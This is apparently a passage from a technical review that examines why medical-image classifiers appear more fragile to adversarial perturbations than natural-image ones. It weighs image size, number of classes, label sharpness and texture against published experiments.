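The smallest budget that changes the answer is |s| / ‖w‖₁. To see how this depends on image size, compare ‖w‖₁ with ‖w‖₂, the square root of the summed squared weights. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

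‖w‖₁ ≤ √d · ‖w‖₂

with equality when all the weights have the same magnitude. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has 3,072 values, and one of 224×224 has 150,528, which is 49 times as many. If ‖w‖₂ is 1 in both cases and the weights are equal in magnitude, the attacker can shift the score by 55ε on the small image and by 388ε on the large one. The bound grows by √49, or 7.

For the study by Joel and colleagues, the calculation gives a factor of 7 for CT and MRI, but only 3.6 for mammograms, which were 116 pixels wide. Image size would then account for most of the eightfold MRI gap but leave part of the CT gap unexplained. The mammogram gap would be almost three times as large as the calculation predicts.

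Image size also doesn't predict which classifiers in the study were easier to attack. The mammogram network had only about a quarter as many inputs as the MRI network but was easier to attack. The CT and MRI images were the same size, yet at 0.001 the attack changed far more of the CT network's answers. The difference was even larger between the two non-medical datasets, MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their images were both 32 pixels wide, but the budgets needed for the attack to succeed on most images differed by about a factor of seven, as much as the calculation gives for going from 32 to 224 pixels.

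The bound also grows by a factor of 7 if ‖w‖₂ and the score stay the same, but training a network on larger images could change both.

### Enlarging a picture also moves the classes apart

Suppose someone enlarges a 32×32 picture to 224×224 by copying each pixel into a 7×7 block. This adds no information. Two pictures enlarged this way differ at 49 times as many pixels as before, so the L2 distance between them grows by a factor of 7. The L∞ distance doesn't change, because the largest difference at any one pixel is the same.

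A classifier could cancel the attacker's advantage by first averaging each block. Every copy then gets 1/49 of the original pixel's weight. The 49 copies together have the same total weight as before, so ‖w‖₁ is unchanged and the attacker needs the same budget. In the inequality, √d has grown by a factor of 7 and ‖w‖₂ has shrunk by the same factor.

So higher resolution doesn't necessarily make an image easier to attack. In real high-resolution images, neighbouring pixels are usually similar, though not identical, and any extra detail gives a classifier more information. Whether larger images are more vulnerable depends on whether ordinary training produces networks that average in this way.

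Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argued in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* that ‖w‖₁, the sum of the weights' absolute values, grows with image size because of how developers set a network's weights before training. The usual method draws each weight at random with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, d. This keeps signals from growing or fading as they pass through the layers, but it makes a typical weight about 1/√d in size. With d weights of that size, ‖w‖₁ grows as √d, whereas keeping it constant would require weights to shrink in proportion to 1/d.

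They proved that this result holds at the start of training for a broad class of convolutional and fully connected networks, almost regardless of the number of layers or how they connect. It also holds for L2 attacks if the typical change per pixel stays the same. The result corrects an earlier argument by Goodfellow and colleagues, who predicted growth in proportion to d because they didn't allow for smaller weights in larger networks. The proof doesn't cover residual networks such as ResNet-50.

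Training could undo this starting condition, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels wide to 64, 128 and 256 by duplicating pixels, and trained networks with the same number of parameters and nearly the same structure at each size. They attacked these networks with PGD at 0.08% of the pixel range, or about 0.2/255. Accuracy without attack was the same at every size, but the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d, and vulnerability grew with it. The images had the same content at every size, and a classifier that averaged each block of duplicated pixels would have been equally robust at all four sizes, so the extra vulnerability came from the networks.

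Adversarial training with PGD weakened the effect of size and, when strong enough, removed it. The adversarially trained networks had the same trade-off between accuracy and robustness at every size, as if the pictures had first been shrunk back to 32 pixels. In a 12-class set of about 80,000 ImageNet photographs, however, adversarially trained networks achieved a better trade-off with the original 256-pixel images than with shrunken versions. High resolution therefore contains information that a robust classifier can use.

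The medical results fit this account. Joel and colleagues also applied PGD adversarial training to their networks. At an attack budget of 0.002, this raised accuracy from 26.92% to 67.72% on CT, from 27.68% to 63.39% on mammograms and from 24.32% to 87.20% on MRI. Each improved accuracy is within about 13 points of the ordinary network's accuracy without an attack, so the size and content of these scans did not make such fragility unavoidable at that budget.

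Network design also affects robustness. Many convolutional networks shrink the image between layers by pooling, which replaces each small block of values with one number. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues showed mathematically that average pooling should reduce the gradients, and in their experiments it made networks more robust, though less than the theory predicted. Max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each block, gave no such protection. The VGG16 networks in the medical comparison used max pooling throughout their convolutional layers.

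### Are adversarial examples unavoidable in large images?

Another line of theory attributes adversarial vulnerability to the geometry of high-dimensional space. If it is right, even the best possible classifier must become vulnerable as images get larger. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) contains the main result.

They treat an image as a point in a cube with one dimension for each of its n pixel values, which run from 0 to 1. A classifier divides the cube into regions, one per class. In a space with many dimensions, a region that fills less than half the cube has a surprising property: nearly all its points lie very close to the edge. This is an instance of what mathematicians call concentration of measure. For an image drawn at random from class i, the probability that the classifier already gets it wrong, or that an adversarial example exists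 within an L2 distance of ε, is at least

1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere in the cube. The density is 1 everywhere if the class's images are spread evenly through the cube. In that case, the probability is above 99% for ε = 1. Spread over the 150,528 values of a 224-pixel image, an L2 distance of 1 is a typical change of only 0.66/255 per value. On a 32-pixel image, it is 4.6/255. Under this assumption, larger images would indeed have to be more vulnerable, again by a factor of 7 per pixel.

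Real images are far from evenly spread through the cube. Most points in it look like static, and all chest X-rays or photographs of pumpkins occupy a tiny part of it. The density U is enormous there, which can make the bound useless.

In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) measured how badly the assumption fails. They estimated the volume of a box just large enough to hold all the images of one class, and wrote it as exp(−λn). For photographs of vegetable seeds, λ averaged 0.80 at 32×32 pixels and 2.91 at 96×96. With these boxes, the theorem guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per value exceeds λ/π. That is a typical change of about half the full pixel range at 32×32 and 96% of it at 96×96, enough to obliterate the picture. The theorem therefore can't explain attacks at 1/255.

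These volumes are rough estimates. A class with fewer images than dimensions fills a box of zero volume, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used flips, rotations, crops and other changes to produce at least 30,000 images per class. Still, the estimates would have to be off by a huge amount for the theorem to apply at such small budgets.

Shafahi and colleagues also tested the role of dimension by copying pixels to enlarge MNIST digits. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues regard that test as inconclusive, mainly because the digits are simple. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues later ran a more informative test by enlarging CIFAR-10 images, but these high-resolution images were also artificial.

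### The same photographs at four sizes

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, shrinking large images to 400, 256, 128 and 64 pixels across so that each dataset showed the same scenes at every size. One dataset contained 15 classes of vegetable seeds, and another, Food-30, contained 30 kinds of food. The third, ResynthDB, contained AI-generated pictures, and the networks had to identify which of ten image generators had made each one. For each dataset and size, they trained four network designs, each in an ordinary version and with three kinds of defence, for a total of 192 networks.

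They searched for the smallest change to each image that fooled each network, then recorded the mean squared error (the average squared change per pixel value) at which 90% of attacks succeeded. As image width rose from 64 to 400 pixels, this error for the most robust network at each size fell about sixfold on Food-30 and more than twentyfold on ResynthDB.

These factors describe squared changes, so they overstate the effect on a pixel. Their square roots can be compared with the √d calculation, which predicts a factor of 400/64, or 6.25. The next table shows how much the typical change per pixel value falls for the undefended networks.

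| Undefended network | Food-30 | ResynthDB |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 2.8 times | 11.5 times |
| MobileNet | 5.3 times | 9.6 times |
| EfficientNet | 3.7 times | 2.9 times |
| CLIP with a small classifier | 2.6 times | 5.1 times |

On Food-30, all four networks became easier to attack as the images grew, but by a factor of less than 6.25. On ResynthDB, the factor was greater than 6.25 for two of them. Image generators leave faint, fine-grained traces, many of which are lost when a picture is shrunk, so networks trained at different sizes probably relied on different evidence. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues likewise suggest that size matters more when a task depends on weak cues. That could apply to some diagnoses, although they tested no medical images.

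The CLIP results separate the effect of picture size from that of the network's input size. CLIP is a large pre-trained image model, and this version resized every picture to 224×224 before processing it. Larger pictures were still easier to attack, even though the network had the same number of inputs in all four cases. This is probably because an attacker changing a 64-pixel picture can't make patterns finer than its pixel grid, even if the network later enlarges the picture. A 400-pixel picture allows much finer patterns.

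If the Food-30 trend also held between 32 and 224 pixels, increasing image size over that range would make a network roughly 3 to 6 times easier to attack, depending on the design. The observed gap was a factor of about 8 for MRI and over 10 for CT, so other causes would have to contribute at least a further factor of 1.4 for MRI and 1.7 for CT. For mammograms, size would account for a factor of only 2 or 3 out of more than 10. These estimates extrapolate from L2 attacks on pictures of food, which is too indirect to give the exact share. Still, size probably matters, though it is unlikely to fully explain all three gaps.

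The cause of the size effect is also an open question. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues say that it could come from high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the design of neural networks. The CIFAR-10 enlargement is good evidence that network design contributes, but it doesn't rule out the other two.

### Natural images that are also 224 pixels wide

The most direct way to remove image size from the comparison is to use natural images as large as the medical ones, and ImageNet allows a rough version of that test. Bai and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 at 0.26/255, and Benz and colleagues attacked one at 0.5/255 and 1/255. Both networks took 224-pixel images. The next table compares their accuracy losses with the medical results from Joel and colleagues. The ImageNet column gives the share of originally correct answers that the attack changed, and the medical columns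 give the estimated share of all answers.

| Budget | Lung CT | Mammogram | Brain MRI | ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 0.26/255 | 66% | 59% | 37% | 77% |
| About 0.5/255 | 95% | 92% | 79% | 98% |
| About 1/255 | 98% | 99% | 100% | 99% |

The large gap has disappeared. At the two smaller budgets, the ImageNet networks lost more of their answers than any medical network. The medical estimates may be somewhat low, because they assume wrong answers change no more easily than right ones. If every wrong answer changed at the smallest budget, the attack would have reversed 77% of correct answers on CT, 71% on mammograms and 41% on MRI. Even then, none of the medical networks did clearly worse than the ImageNet one.

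The ImageNet networks faced stronger attacks, AutoAttack in the first row and 20 steps of PGD in the others, and an attack succeeded if it produced any of 999 wrong answers. These networks also had a different design. The table therefore can't show that medical images are harder to attack. But medical networks look about ten times as fragile as a CIFAR-10 network and ordinary beside an ImageNet network, so the choice of natural images matters as much as anything specific to medicine.

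The comparison also depends on the pixel scale. Joel and colleagues give the valid range of pixel values as 0 to 1, but also say they normalised pixels to unit variance. Values between 0 and 1 can't have a variance above 0.25, so the two statements must describe different stages of processing. If they attacked the normalised pixels, the changes on the original 0-to-1 scale were smaller than the stated budgets. With a standard deviation of 0.2, for example, a budget of 0.001 would be only about 0.05/255 on that scale, and the medical networks would be much more fragile than the ImageNet one after all.

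The scale matters less for the comparison with CIFAR-10, because Joel and colleagues processed all five datasets in the same way. Normalisation could still favour some datasets over others. Dividing by the standard deviation magnifies changes more in a low-contrast dataset, so the same change to the original pixels changes the network's input more. The size of this effect depends on the datasets' standard deviations, which Joel and colleagues don't report.

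Konz and Mazurowski avoided the problem of unequal sizes by resizing every dataset, natural and medical, to 224×224.

### Classes, training data and accuracy

The five classifiers differed in number of classes as well as image size. The medical tasks had two classes and the others ten, which should have made the medical networks slightly harder to attack, because the attacker had fewer wrong answers to aim for. As a rough guide to the size of this effect, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found that with 10 to 30 classes, forcing a particular wrong answer took a typical change per pixel 1.5 to 2 times as large, on average, as causing any wrong answer. The number of classes therefore can't explain the medical gap, and correcting for it might widen the gap a little.

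The amount of training data differed far more, from about 1,100 mammogram lesions, 1,700 lung nodules and 2,700 MRI images to 50,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and 60,000 MNIST digits. Joel and colleagues also set a higher limit on passes through the data for the medical networks (100 or 200) than for CIFAR-10 (60) or MNIST (20). Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found that continuing to train after the loss had reached its minimum could add a little accuracy but badly damaged robustness. That might have affected the medical networks, although Joel and colleagues stopped training early if a network no longer improved.

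The network was not quite the same either, because the first of VGG16's final fully connected layers grows with the area of the image. That layer receives 25,088 values at 224 pixels but only 512 at 32 pixels, which reduces the whole network from about 122 million parameters to about 21 million.

The CT and mammogram networks were also poor classifiers, wrong on about a quarter of images before any attack. An image that a network can barely classify lies close to the boundary between two answers, so a small change will move it across. Joel and colleagues tested this by removing the most easily attacked fifth of the test images. Accuracy on the remaining images rose from 75.41% to 81.31% for CT, from 76.43% to 80.13% for mammograms and from 93.64% to 98.82% for MRI. By these figures, the removed images accounted for about 85% of the MRI network's errors, 40% of the CT network's and a third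 of the mammogram network's.

Some of the fragility on CT and mammograms may therefore reflect difficult diagnoses or too little training data. Low accuracy is a less plausible explanation for the fragility on MRI, where the network classified nearly 94% of images correctly. Half its answers still changed at about an eighth of the budget that the CIFAR-10 network withstood.

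## Do medical classes lie closer together?

Image size can explain much of the gap between medical networks and a CIFAR-10 network, but probably not all of it. The labels may also contribute, because telling a healthy lung from one with a small nodule is a finer distinction than telling a ship from a horse. If images with different labels lie close together, a small change to an image might be enough to change the network's answer. The number of classes also matters, but it favours the medical networks.

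### More classes make a network easier to attack

Ma and colleagues extended their chest X-ray task from two classes to three and then four, adding X-rays labelled only "mass" and then those labelled only "nodule". The table gives accuracy at a maximum perturbation of 0.3/255.

| Attack | Two classes | Three classes | Four classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.99% | 90.01% | 84.26% |
| FGSM | 16.26% | 10.07% | 3.01% |
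| BIM | 1.60% | 0.72% | 0.19% |
| PGD | 0.56% | 0.30% | 0.08% |
| CW | 0.49% | 1.84% | 0.17% |

Accuracy under attack fell each time a class was added, except under CW, which was least effective against the three-class network. FGSM shows the trend most clearly because the other attacks left so few correct answers to compare. Accuracy without attack also fell, but not nearly enough to explain a drop from 16.26% to 3.01%.

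Nodules and masses are both rounded shadows in the lung, and radiologists distinguish them mainly by size, so the fourth class is close to the third. This experiment therefore can't separate the effect of having more classes from the effect of having closer ones.

Other experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the number of classes. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) compares nine classifiers trained on different numbers of classes but the same total number of images. Robustness to FGSM still fell as the number of classes increased. *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) reports the same trend for ordinary networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

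Part of this comes from the attacker having more wrong answers to choose from. Qian, Kalimeris and colleagues (2020) controlled for that in *Robustness from Simple Classifiers*. They trained ResNet-18 networks to pick out one CIFAR-10 class, such as dogs. Some networks had a single label for everything else, while others had separate labels for some or all of the remaining nine classes. An attack succeeded only if it moved a picture into or out of the chosen class, so every network faced the same test. Averaged over 20 random orderings of the classes, networks with two or four labels were clearly more robust than those with ten, although going from ten to six made little difference. Extra labels therefore did some harm even when they gave the attacker no extra ways to succeed. These networks were adversarially trained, so the size of the effect may differ in ordinary ones.

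*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) derives a theoretical bound on the probability that a small change can fool a classifier. For equally common classes, this bound rises with the number of classes.

In *From Attack to Defense* (2024), one attack needed more noise when there were fewer classes, as in the other experiments. Two black-box attacks seem to show the opposite, since they needed smaller perturbations against CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 networks than against ImageNet networks, which have more classes. But ImageNet images are also much larger, and these attacks usually minimise L2 distance, which grows with image size for the same change per pixel.

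On balance, ImageNet's 1,000 classes should make it the easier target, so any remaining medical gap needs another cause.

### How label sharpness measures closeness

Konz and Mazurowski removed the difference in class numbers by giving every network a two-class task. Their seven medical datasets all came from radiology:

- MRI scans of the brain, breast and prostate
- CT scans of the brain
- X-rays of the chest, the knee and other bones and joints

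For the four natural datasets (ImageNet, CIFAR-10, SVHN and MNIST), the researchers picked two classes at random and averaged the results over five such pairs. They resized every image to 224×224 and trained six networks (ResNet-18, -34 and -50, and VGG-13, -16 and -19) on 500 to 1,750 images. They used the same training sizes for every dataset and equal numbers of images from each class.

To describe how close the classes lie, they introduced label sharpness, K. Write x for an image and y for its label, which is 0 or 1. Then

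K = max over all pairs (j, k) of |y_j − y_k| / ‖x_j − x_k‖₂

The numerator is 0 for two images with the same label and 1 for two with different labels. K is therefore 1 divided by the L2 distance between the two closest images with different labels. Konz and Mazurowski estimated K from 1,000 images per dataset, half from each class, which gives 250,000 pairs with different labels.

To see how the measure behaves, suppose a dataset has two healthy images and two diseased ones, each with only two pixels whose values range from 0 to 1. The L2 distances between the images are as follows.

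| | Diseased (0.5, 0.7) | Diseased (0.9, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy (0.2, 0.3) | 0.50 | 0.86 |
| Healthy (0.1, 0.1) | 0.72 | 1.06 |

The smallest distance is 0.50, so K = 1/0.50 = 2. The two healthy images are 0.22 apart, but that distance doesn't count because they share a label. Adding another diseased image at (0.26, 0.38), 0.10 from the first healthy image, raises K from 2 to 10. A single unusual pair can therefore determine K for a whole dataset. If the same image appeared twice with different labels, K would be infinite.

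### The published values and their scale

Konz and Mazurowski report a typical K of about 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ for medical datasets and 1 × 10⁻⁴ for natural ones. The inverse of K is the distance between the closest images with different labels, so that distance is typically about 4,000 in a medical dataset and 10,000 in a natural one.

Those distances are impossible on the stated pixel scale of 0 to 1. On that scale, two 224 × 224 colour images can be at most √150,528, or about 388, apart, which happens when one is all black and the other all white. For greyscale images the limit is 224. If pixel values run from 0 to 255, the limits rise to about 99,000 and 57,000, well above the published distances.

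An example published with the code supports this reading. Konz and Mazurowski show a K of 0.106 for two CIFAR-10 classes, with images 32 pixels wide and pixel values from 0 to 1. Enlarging the images to 224 pixels makes distances about 7 times as large, and changing the scale to 0–255 makes them another 255 times as large. K should then be about 0.106 / (7 × 255), or 0.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is close to the published natural-image value. If the scale had stayed at 0 to 1, K would be about 0.015, or about 150 times the published value.

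The scale doesn't affect the ranking of the datasets as long as it is the same for all of them. The number of colour channels could, because the main measurements use each dataset's original number. Copying a greyscale image into three identical channels increases its L2 distances by a factor of √3. If all seven medical datasets had one channel, converting them to three would lower their typical K from 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ to about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, which is much nearer the natural value. However, Konz and Mazurowski repeated the measurement with every image in three channels and report similar results.

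The choice of scan slices may also have raised some of the medical values. In the breast and brain MRI datasets, a slice that shows a tumour is positive, and a slice at least five positions from any positive slice is negative. Unlike CIFAR-10, these datasets can therefore include images with both labels from one patient's scan, and two slices of the same breast are likely to look more alike than slices from two different patients.

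A high K needn't mean that the signs of disease are subtle. Konz and Mazurowski give the example of a small breast tumour, which changes the label but leaves most of the image as it was. But K is calculated from whole images, usually of different people, and most of the distance between them has nothing to do with disease. Chest X-rays share the same anatomy and framing, so any two of them, whatever their labels, are likely to be closer than a photograph of a ship and one of a horse. The formula leaves out pairs with the same label, so it can't show whether the two classes are close to each other or all the images are.

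### Does sharpness predict vulnerability?

If close classes make a network vulnerable, an attack should do more damage on datasets with a higher K. Konz and Mazurowski tested this with FGSM, a weak attack, at budgets from 1/255 to 8/255, and measured how much the average loss rose. The table gives the correlation between this rise and K, first across all eleven datasets and then within each group.

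| Network | All, 1/255 | All, 8/255 | Medical, 1/255 | Medical, 8/255 | Natural, 1/255 | Natural, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.31 | −0.39 | −0.58 |
| ResNet-34 | 0.48 | 0.18 | 0.26 | −0.23 | −0.37 | −0.47 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.04 | −0.39 | −0.48 |
| VGG-13 | 0.47 | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.56 | −0.36 | −0.50 |
| VGG-16 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.66 | −0.38 | −0.43 |
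| VGG-19 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.49 | −0.24 | −0.66 |

Every correlation is positive across all the datasets, as Konz and Mazurowski predicted. They conclude that medical networks are typically more vulnerable and that label sharpness helps explain why.

The results within each group, given in the appendix, make that explanation much less convincing. Among natural datasets, the correlation is negative for every network at every budget, so the attack tended to do less damage on datasets with closer classes. Among medical datasets, the correlation stays positive for the VGG networks. For the ResNets it shrinks as the budget grows, and for ResNet-34 it turns negative.

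The medical datasets generally have a higher K and a larger rise in loss, which is enough to produce a positive correlation across both groups even if label sharpness has no effect. Any other property that separates radiology from everyday photographs, such as a lack of colour, would produce a similar correlation. Evidence that sharpness itself matters has to come from comparisons within a group, where most of those other differences are smaller.

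There are too few datasets to settle the question that way. With each dataset as one point, a correlation must exceed about 0.60 to be significant at the 5% level with eleven points, 0.75 with seven and 0.95 with four. Across all datasets, the correlation is significant for three of the six networks at 1/255 and for none at 8/255. No correlation within either group is significant. The positive medical results therefore don't establish the hypothesis, nor do the negative natural-image results refute it.

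The rise in loss is also an awkward measure here. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten would not change its answers or which attacks succeed, but a successful attack would raise the loss roughly ten times as much. A group of networks with larger logits could look more vulnerable without being easier to fool.

Equal training sizes also didn't produce equally good classifiers. With 9,250 training images, the two-class CIFAR-10 networks had a test loss of 0.08 to 0.18, while the chest X-ray networks had 0.60 to 0.77. A network that always gave both classes a probability of 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. The X-ray networks weren't necessarily guessing, since a few confident mistakes can raise the average a lot, but they had clearly learned the task less well. Some of their extra fragility may reflect harder diagnoses, as with the CT and mammogram networks of Joel and colleagues.

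Konz and Mazurowski also tested six networks on detecting melanocytic nevi, or moles, in skin-lesion photographs. These images are in colour, like natural images, but have standardised framing, like radiology images. K was about 1 × 10⁻⁴, at the upper end of the natural datasets and below all seven radiology datasets, so under the hypothesis the networks' robustness should fall between the two groups. Some of the networks did fall in between, and others were close to the natural-image networks.

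This modestly supports the hypothesis, but a theory that attributed the gap to some other feature of radiology images would have predicted much the same result. It also fits poorly with the dermoscopy network of Ma and colleagues, which was about as fragile under PGD at 1/255 as their X-ray network. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the skin tasks and attacks were different. Still, a classifier of skin lesion photographs can fail below 1/255 even when the lesion photographs have a K similar to that of natural images.

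A cleaner test would keep the images the same and change only the labels. Konz and Mazurowski did this with brain CT scans, but they studied accuracy and didn't attack the networks. Label sharpness, K, was 2.1 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting any kind of bleeding and 1.45 × 10⁻⁴ for detecting only epidural bleeding, which lies between the skull and the brain's outer membrane. All six architectures were more accurate on the epidural task, at 80% to 85% compared with 73% to 76%, but test loss was lower for only four of them and higher for VGG-16 and VGG-19. Attacking the twelve trained networks, six for each task, would show much more directly whether label sharpness affects robustness.

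### A theorem about the wrong images

The case for label sharpness also has a mathematical part. A function has a Lipschitz constant of K if its output never changes by more than K per unit of distance between inputs. Label sharpness estimates this constant for the true labels. A trained network has its own constant, K_f. Let M be the network's margin on an image, which is the gap between its output for the right class and its output for the wrong one. To fool the network, an attacker has to close that gap, and K_f limits how fast it can close. The robustness radius R, the smallest change that produces a wrong answer, therefore satisfies

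R ≥ M / (√2 · K_f)

Konz and Mazurowski then argue that K_f approaches K as the training set grows, and conclude that the lower bound on the average radius scales as 1/K. On this account, the bound on robustness decreases as labels get sharper.

But the bound can fall without any change in the radius itself. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) describes a case with two training images that have different labels and a classifier whose output jumps from one label to the other halfway between them. Because of the jump, no finite K_f exists and the bound guarantees nothing. If the images are 10 apart, an attacker would still have to move either one by 5 to change its classification, and no classifier could require a larger move for both.

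The step from K_f to K is a more serious problem. The argument compares the network with the true labels only on real images, and a footnote explicitly excludes adversarially changed ones. An attack produces images outside that set, where the network's output can change much faster than the labels do.

The published values suggest that K_f is several times as large as K near the attacked images. If K_f equalled K, at 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, and the margin were 1, the largest possible when outputs are probabilities, no L2 change smaller than 1 / (√2 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁴), or about 2,800 on the 0–255 scale, could fool the network. An attack at 2/255 changes a greyscale image by at most 2 × 224, or 448, and a colour image by at most 776. Yet Konz and Mazurowski say that attacks of this size made their medical networks' predictions completely unreliable. If K_f equalled K, this could happen only if margins were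 typically below about 0.16 for greyscale images or 0.27 for colour ones, which seems unlikely for networks trained until they fit every training image.

The underlying bound also concerns L2 distance, whereas Konz and Mazurowski define the radius in L∞. This mismatch is easier to repair. Changing each of an image's n values by ε gives an L2 distance of √n · ε, so converting the guarantee to L∞ divides it by √n, which is 224 for their greyscale images and 388 for their colour ones. The converted guarantee is much weaker, but it still scales as 1/K among images with the same number of values.

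Because K_f can be much larger than K, the theorem adds little to what the correlations show. It would explain the attacks only if the network were as smooth between and around the real images as the labels are across those images.

### The labels leave room for a robust classifier

Even if networks are steeper than they need to be, they might be unable to resist an attack. A healthy scan might be close enough to a diseased one for an attacker to turn one into the other, as with the closest traffic signs. The K values allow a rough check of whether this is so.

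| On the 0–255 scale | Medical, greyscale | Natural, colour |
|---|---|---|
| Typical label sharpness | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁴ |
| L2 distance between closest images with different labels | 4,000 | 10,000 |
| Largest L2 size of a 2/255 perturbation | 448 | 776 |
| Distance divided by perturbation | 8.9 | 12.9 |

The closest healthy and diseased scans are about nine times as far apart as a 2/255 attack can move either one. Since both could be attacked at once, it is fairer to use half that distance, which is still more than four times the perturbation. For medical images stored in three channels, half the distance would be about 2.6 times the perturbation.

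The same numbers give a minimum separation in L∞. If two greyscale images are 4,000 apart in L2, at least one pixel must differ by 4,000/224, or about 18 steps on the 0–255 scale. A classifier could therefore withstand perturbations of almost 9/255 on both images. With three channels, that limit is about 5/255. Real differences between scans are uneven, so the true L∞ separation is probably larger. The medical networks of Ma and colleagues failed below 1/255, but these distances between labels did not make failure at that size unavoidable.

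This calculation uses typical values for a group of datasets, each based on a sample of 1,000 images. A full dataset could contain closer pairs, and one with an unusually high K would have a smaller margin. But the closest pair would have to be several times closer to explain failures under such small perturbations.

In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020), Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues measured L∞ separation in four natural datasets by comparing each training image with every training image of a different class. One of the datasets, Restricted ImageNet, uses a subset of ImageNet's classes. Pixel values run from 0 to 1.

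| Dataset | Usual attack budget | Closest training images with different labels |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

In every dataset, the closest two images from different classes are separated by at least three times the usual perturbation budget. For SVHN, this holds only after removing three images, including a duplicate with two different labels. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and very noisy images.

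Yang and colleagues proved that such a separation is enough for a perfectly accurate and robust classifier to exist. Suppose images from different classes are always at least 2r apart, and the classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An attacker who moves an image by less than r leaves it less than r from its own class and more than r from every other, so its classification doesn't change.

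The proof doesn't provide a way to train such a classifier, because the rule requires knowing every image that could belong to each class. When only a sample is available, a new healthy chest X-ray may lie closer to a diseased training image than to any healthy one. Yang and colleagues found that robustly trained networks performed much better on training images than on test images, which they attribute to current training methods. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also concludes that the difficulty lies in learning robust classifiers that generalise, and stresses the amount of training data.

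Yang and colleagues included no medical images, but their argument applies to any dataset whose classes are separated. Close classes in medical datasets might still make a robust boundary harder to learn from a few thousand scans. The vulnerability would then depend on the training data and method as well as the labels.

### Look-alike birds

Natural images can have closely related classes too, so researchers can use them to study the effect of class closeness without the other peculiarities of medical scans. They often use CUB-200, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species.

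*Measuring Dataset Granularity* (2019) contains the best-controlled experiment. It compares three sets of 50 bird species from CUB-200: one of look-alikes, one of clearly different birds, and one chosen at random. The researchers fine-tuned the same ImageNet ResNet-50 on each set, then used DeepFool to find the smallest change that made it misclassify an image. They divided the L2 norm of that change by the L2 norm of the image. In a second test, they limited the attack to five steps and measured the remaining accuracy.

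| Set of 50 species | Average smallest change | Accuracy after five-step attack |
|---|---|---|
| Look-alike | 0.95% | 1.07% |
| Random | 1.59% | 3.74% |
| Clearly different | 2.16% | 6.94% |

The change needed to fool the classifier was less than half as large for look-alike species as for clearly different ones. Because the network design, number of classes and general subject were the same, this is much stronger evidence for an effect of closeness between classes than the correlations across medical and natural datasets. Some of the difference may come from lower accuracy, because look-alike species are harder to classify even without an attack.

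Two other bird studies point in the same direction. In *Understanding Misclassifications by Attributes* (2019), attacks reduced an ordinary classifier's accuracy more on CUB-200 than on a dataset of broader animal classes. *Towards Robust Fine-grained Recognition by Maximal Separation of Discriminative Features* (2020) describes a training method that pushes the internal features of different species apart. A VGG-16 network trained this way, without adversarial examples, kept 21.8% accuracy under ten steps of PGD at 8/255, while an adversarially trained VGG-16 kept 16.9%. Ten steps is a fairly light test for a new defence, so the 21.8% may be too high.

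Label sharpness is based on pixel distances, and none of these studies measured closeness that way. The look-alike species were close in features, the values that a network trained on ImageNet computes in its later layers. Two sparrows of different species can be close in features but far apart in pixels if one is photographed against a hedge and the other against a clear sky. Two brain scans can be close in pixels because they share a black background and the outline of a skull. The bird results make it plausible that subtle diagnoses produce fragile networks, but they don't show that the pixel distances behind K are the reason.

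They also show a weakness in the medical comparison. Konz and Mazurowski chose their natural classes at random, and most random pairs from ImageNet have little in common, while every medical task required a distinction within one kind of image. A fairer comparison would use natural classes that are hard to tell apart. *Measuring Dataset Granularity* lists cats and dogs, otters and seals, and boys and girls among the most difficult pairs in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and two similar species of sparrow would be a hard pair at full image size. If a network trained on such a pair were as easy to attack as one trained on chest X-rays, the difference would come from how hard the classes are to tell apart, not from the medical images themselves.

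## Do texture and other image statistics explain the gap?

Some researchers attribute the gap to the images themselves. Ma and colleagues argue that biological texture makes a network sensitive to changes across too much of the image. Others point to the uniform way hospitals take images, or suspect that medical networks depend on patterns too faint for a person to see. The evidence for these ideas ranges from a few example images to a careful experiment on five medical datasets.

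### Texture and saliency maps

A saliency map shows the absolute value of the loss gradient at each pixel, so the pixels that affect the loss most strongly are the brightest. Ma and colleagues drew these maps for several ImageNet and medical images, and found much larger bright areas in some of the medical ones. They suggest that rich biological texture makes the network sensitive to areas that may have nothing to do with the diagnosis, which gives an attacker more pixels to exploit. They concede that this only partly explains the gap, because some natural images also have complex textures.

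A large bright area doesn't by itself make an image easy to attack. Suppose the gradient has magnitude a over a share s of the image's d values and is zero everywhere else. For a small budget ε, an L∞ attack then raises the loss by about

ε · s · d · a

so strength matters as much as area. Take a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels and a budget of 1/255. A gradient of 0.001 over 40% of the values allows a rise of about 0.24, while a gradient of 0.01 over only 10% of them allows 0.59. The second image is easier to attack, although its bright area is a quarter of the size.

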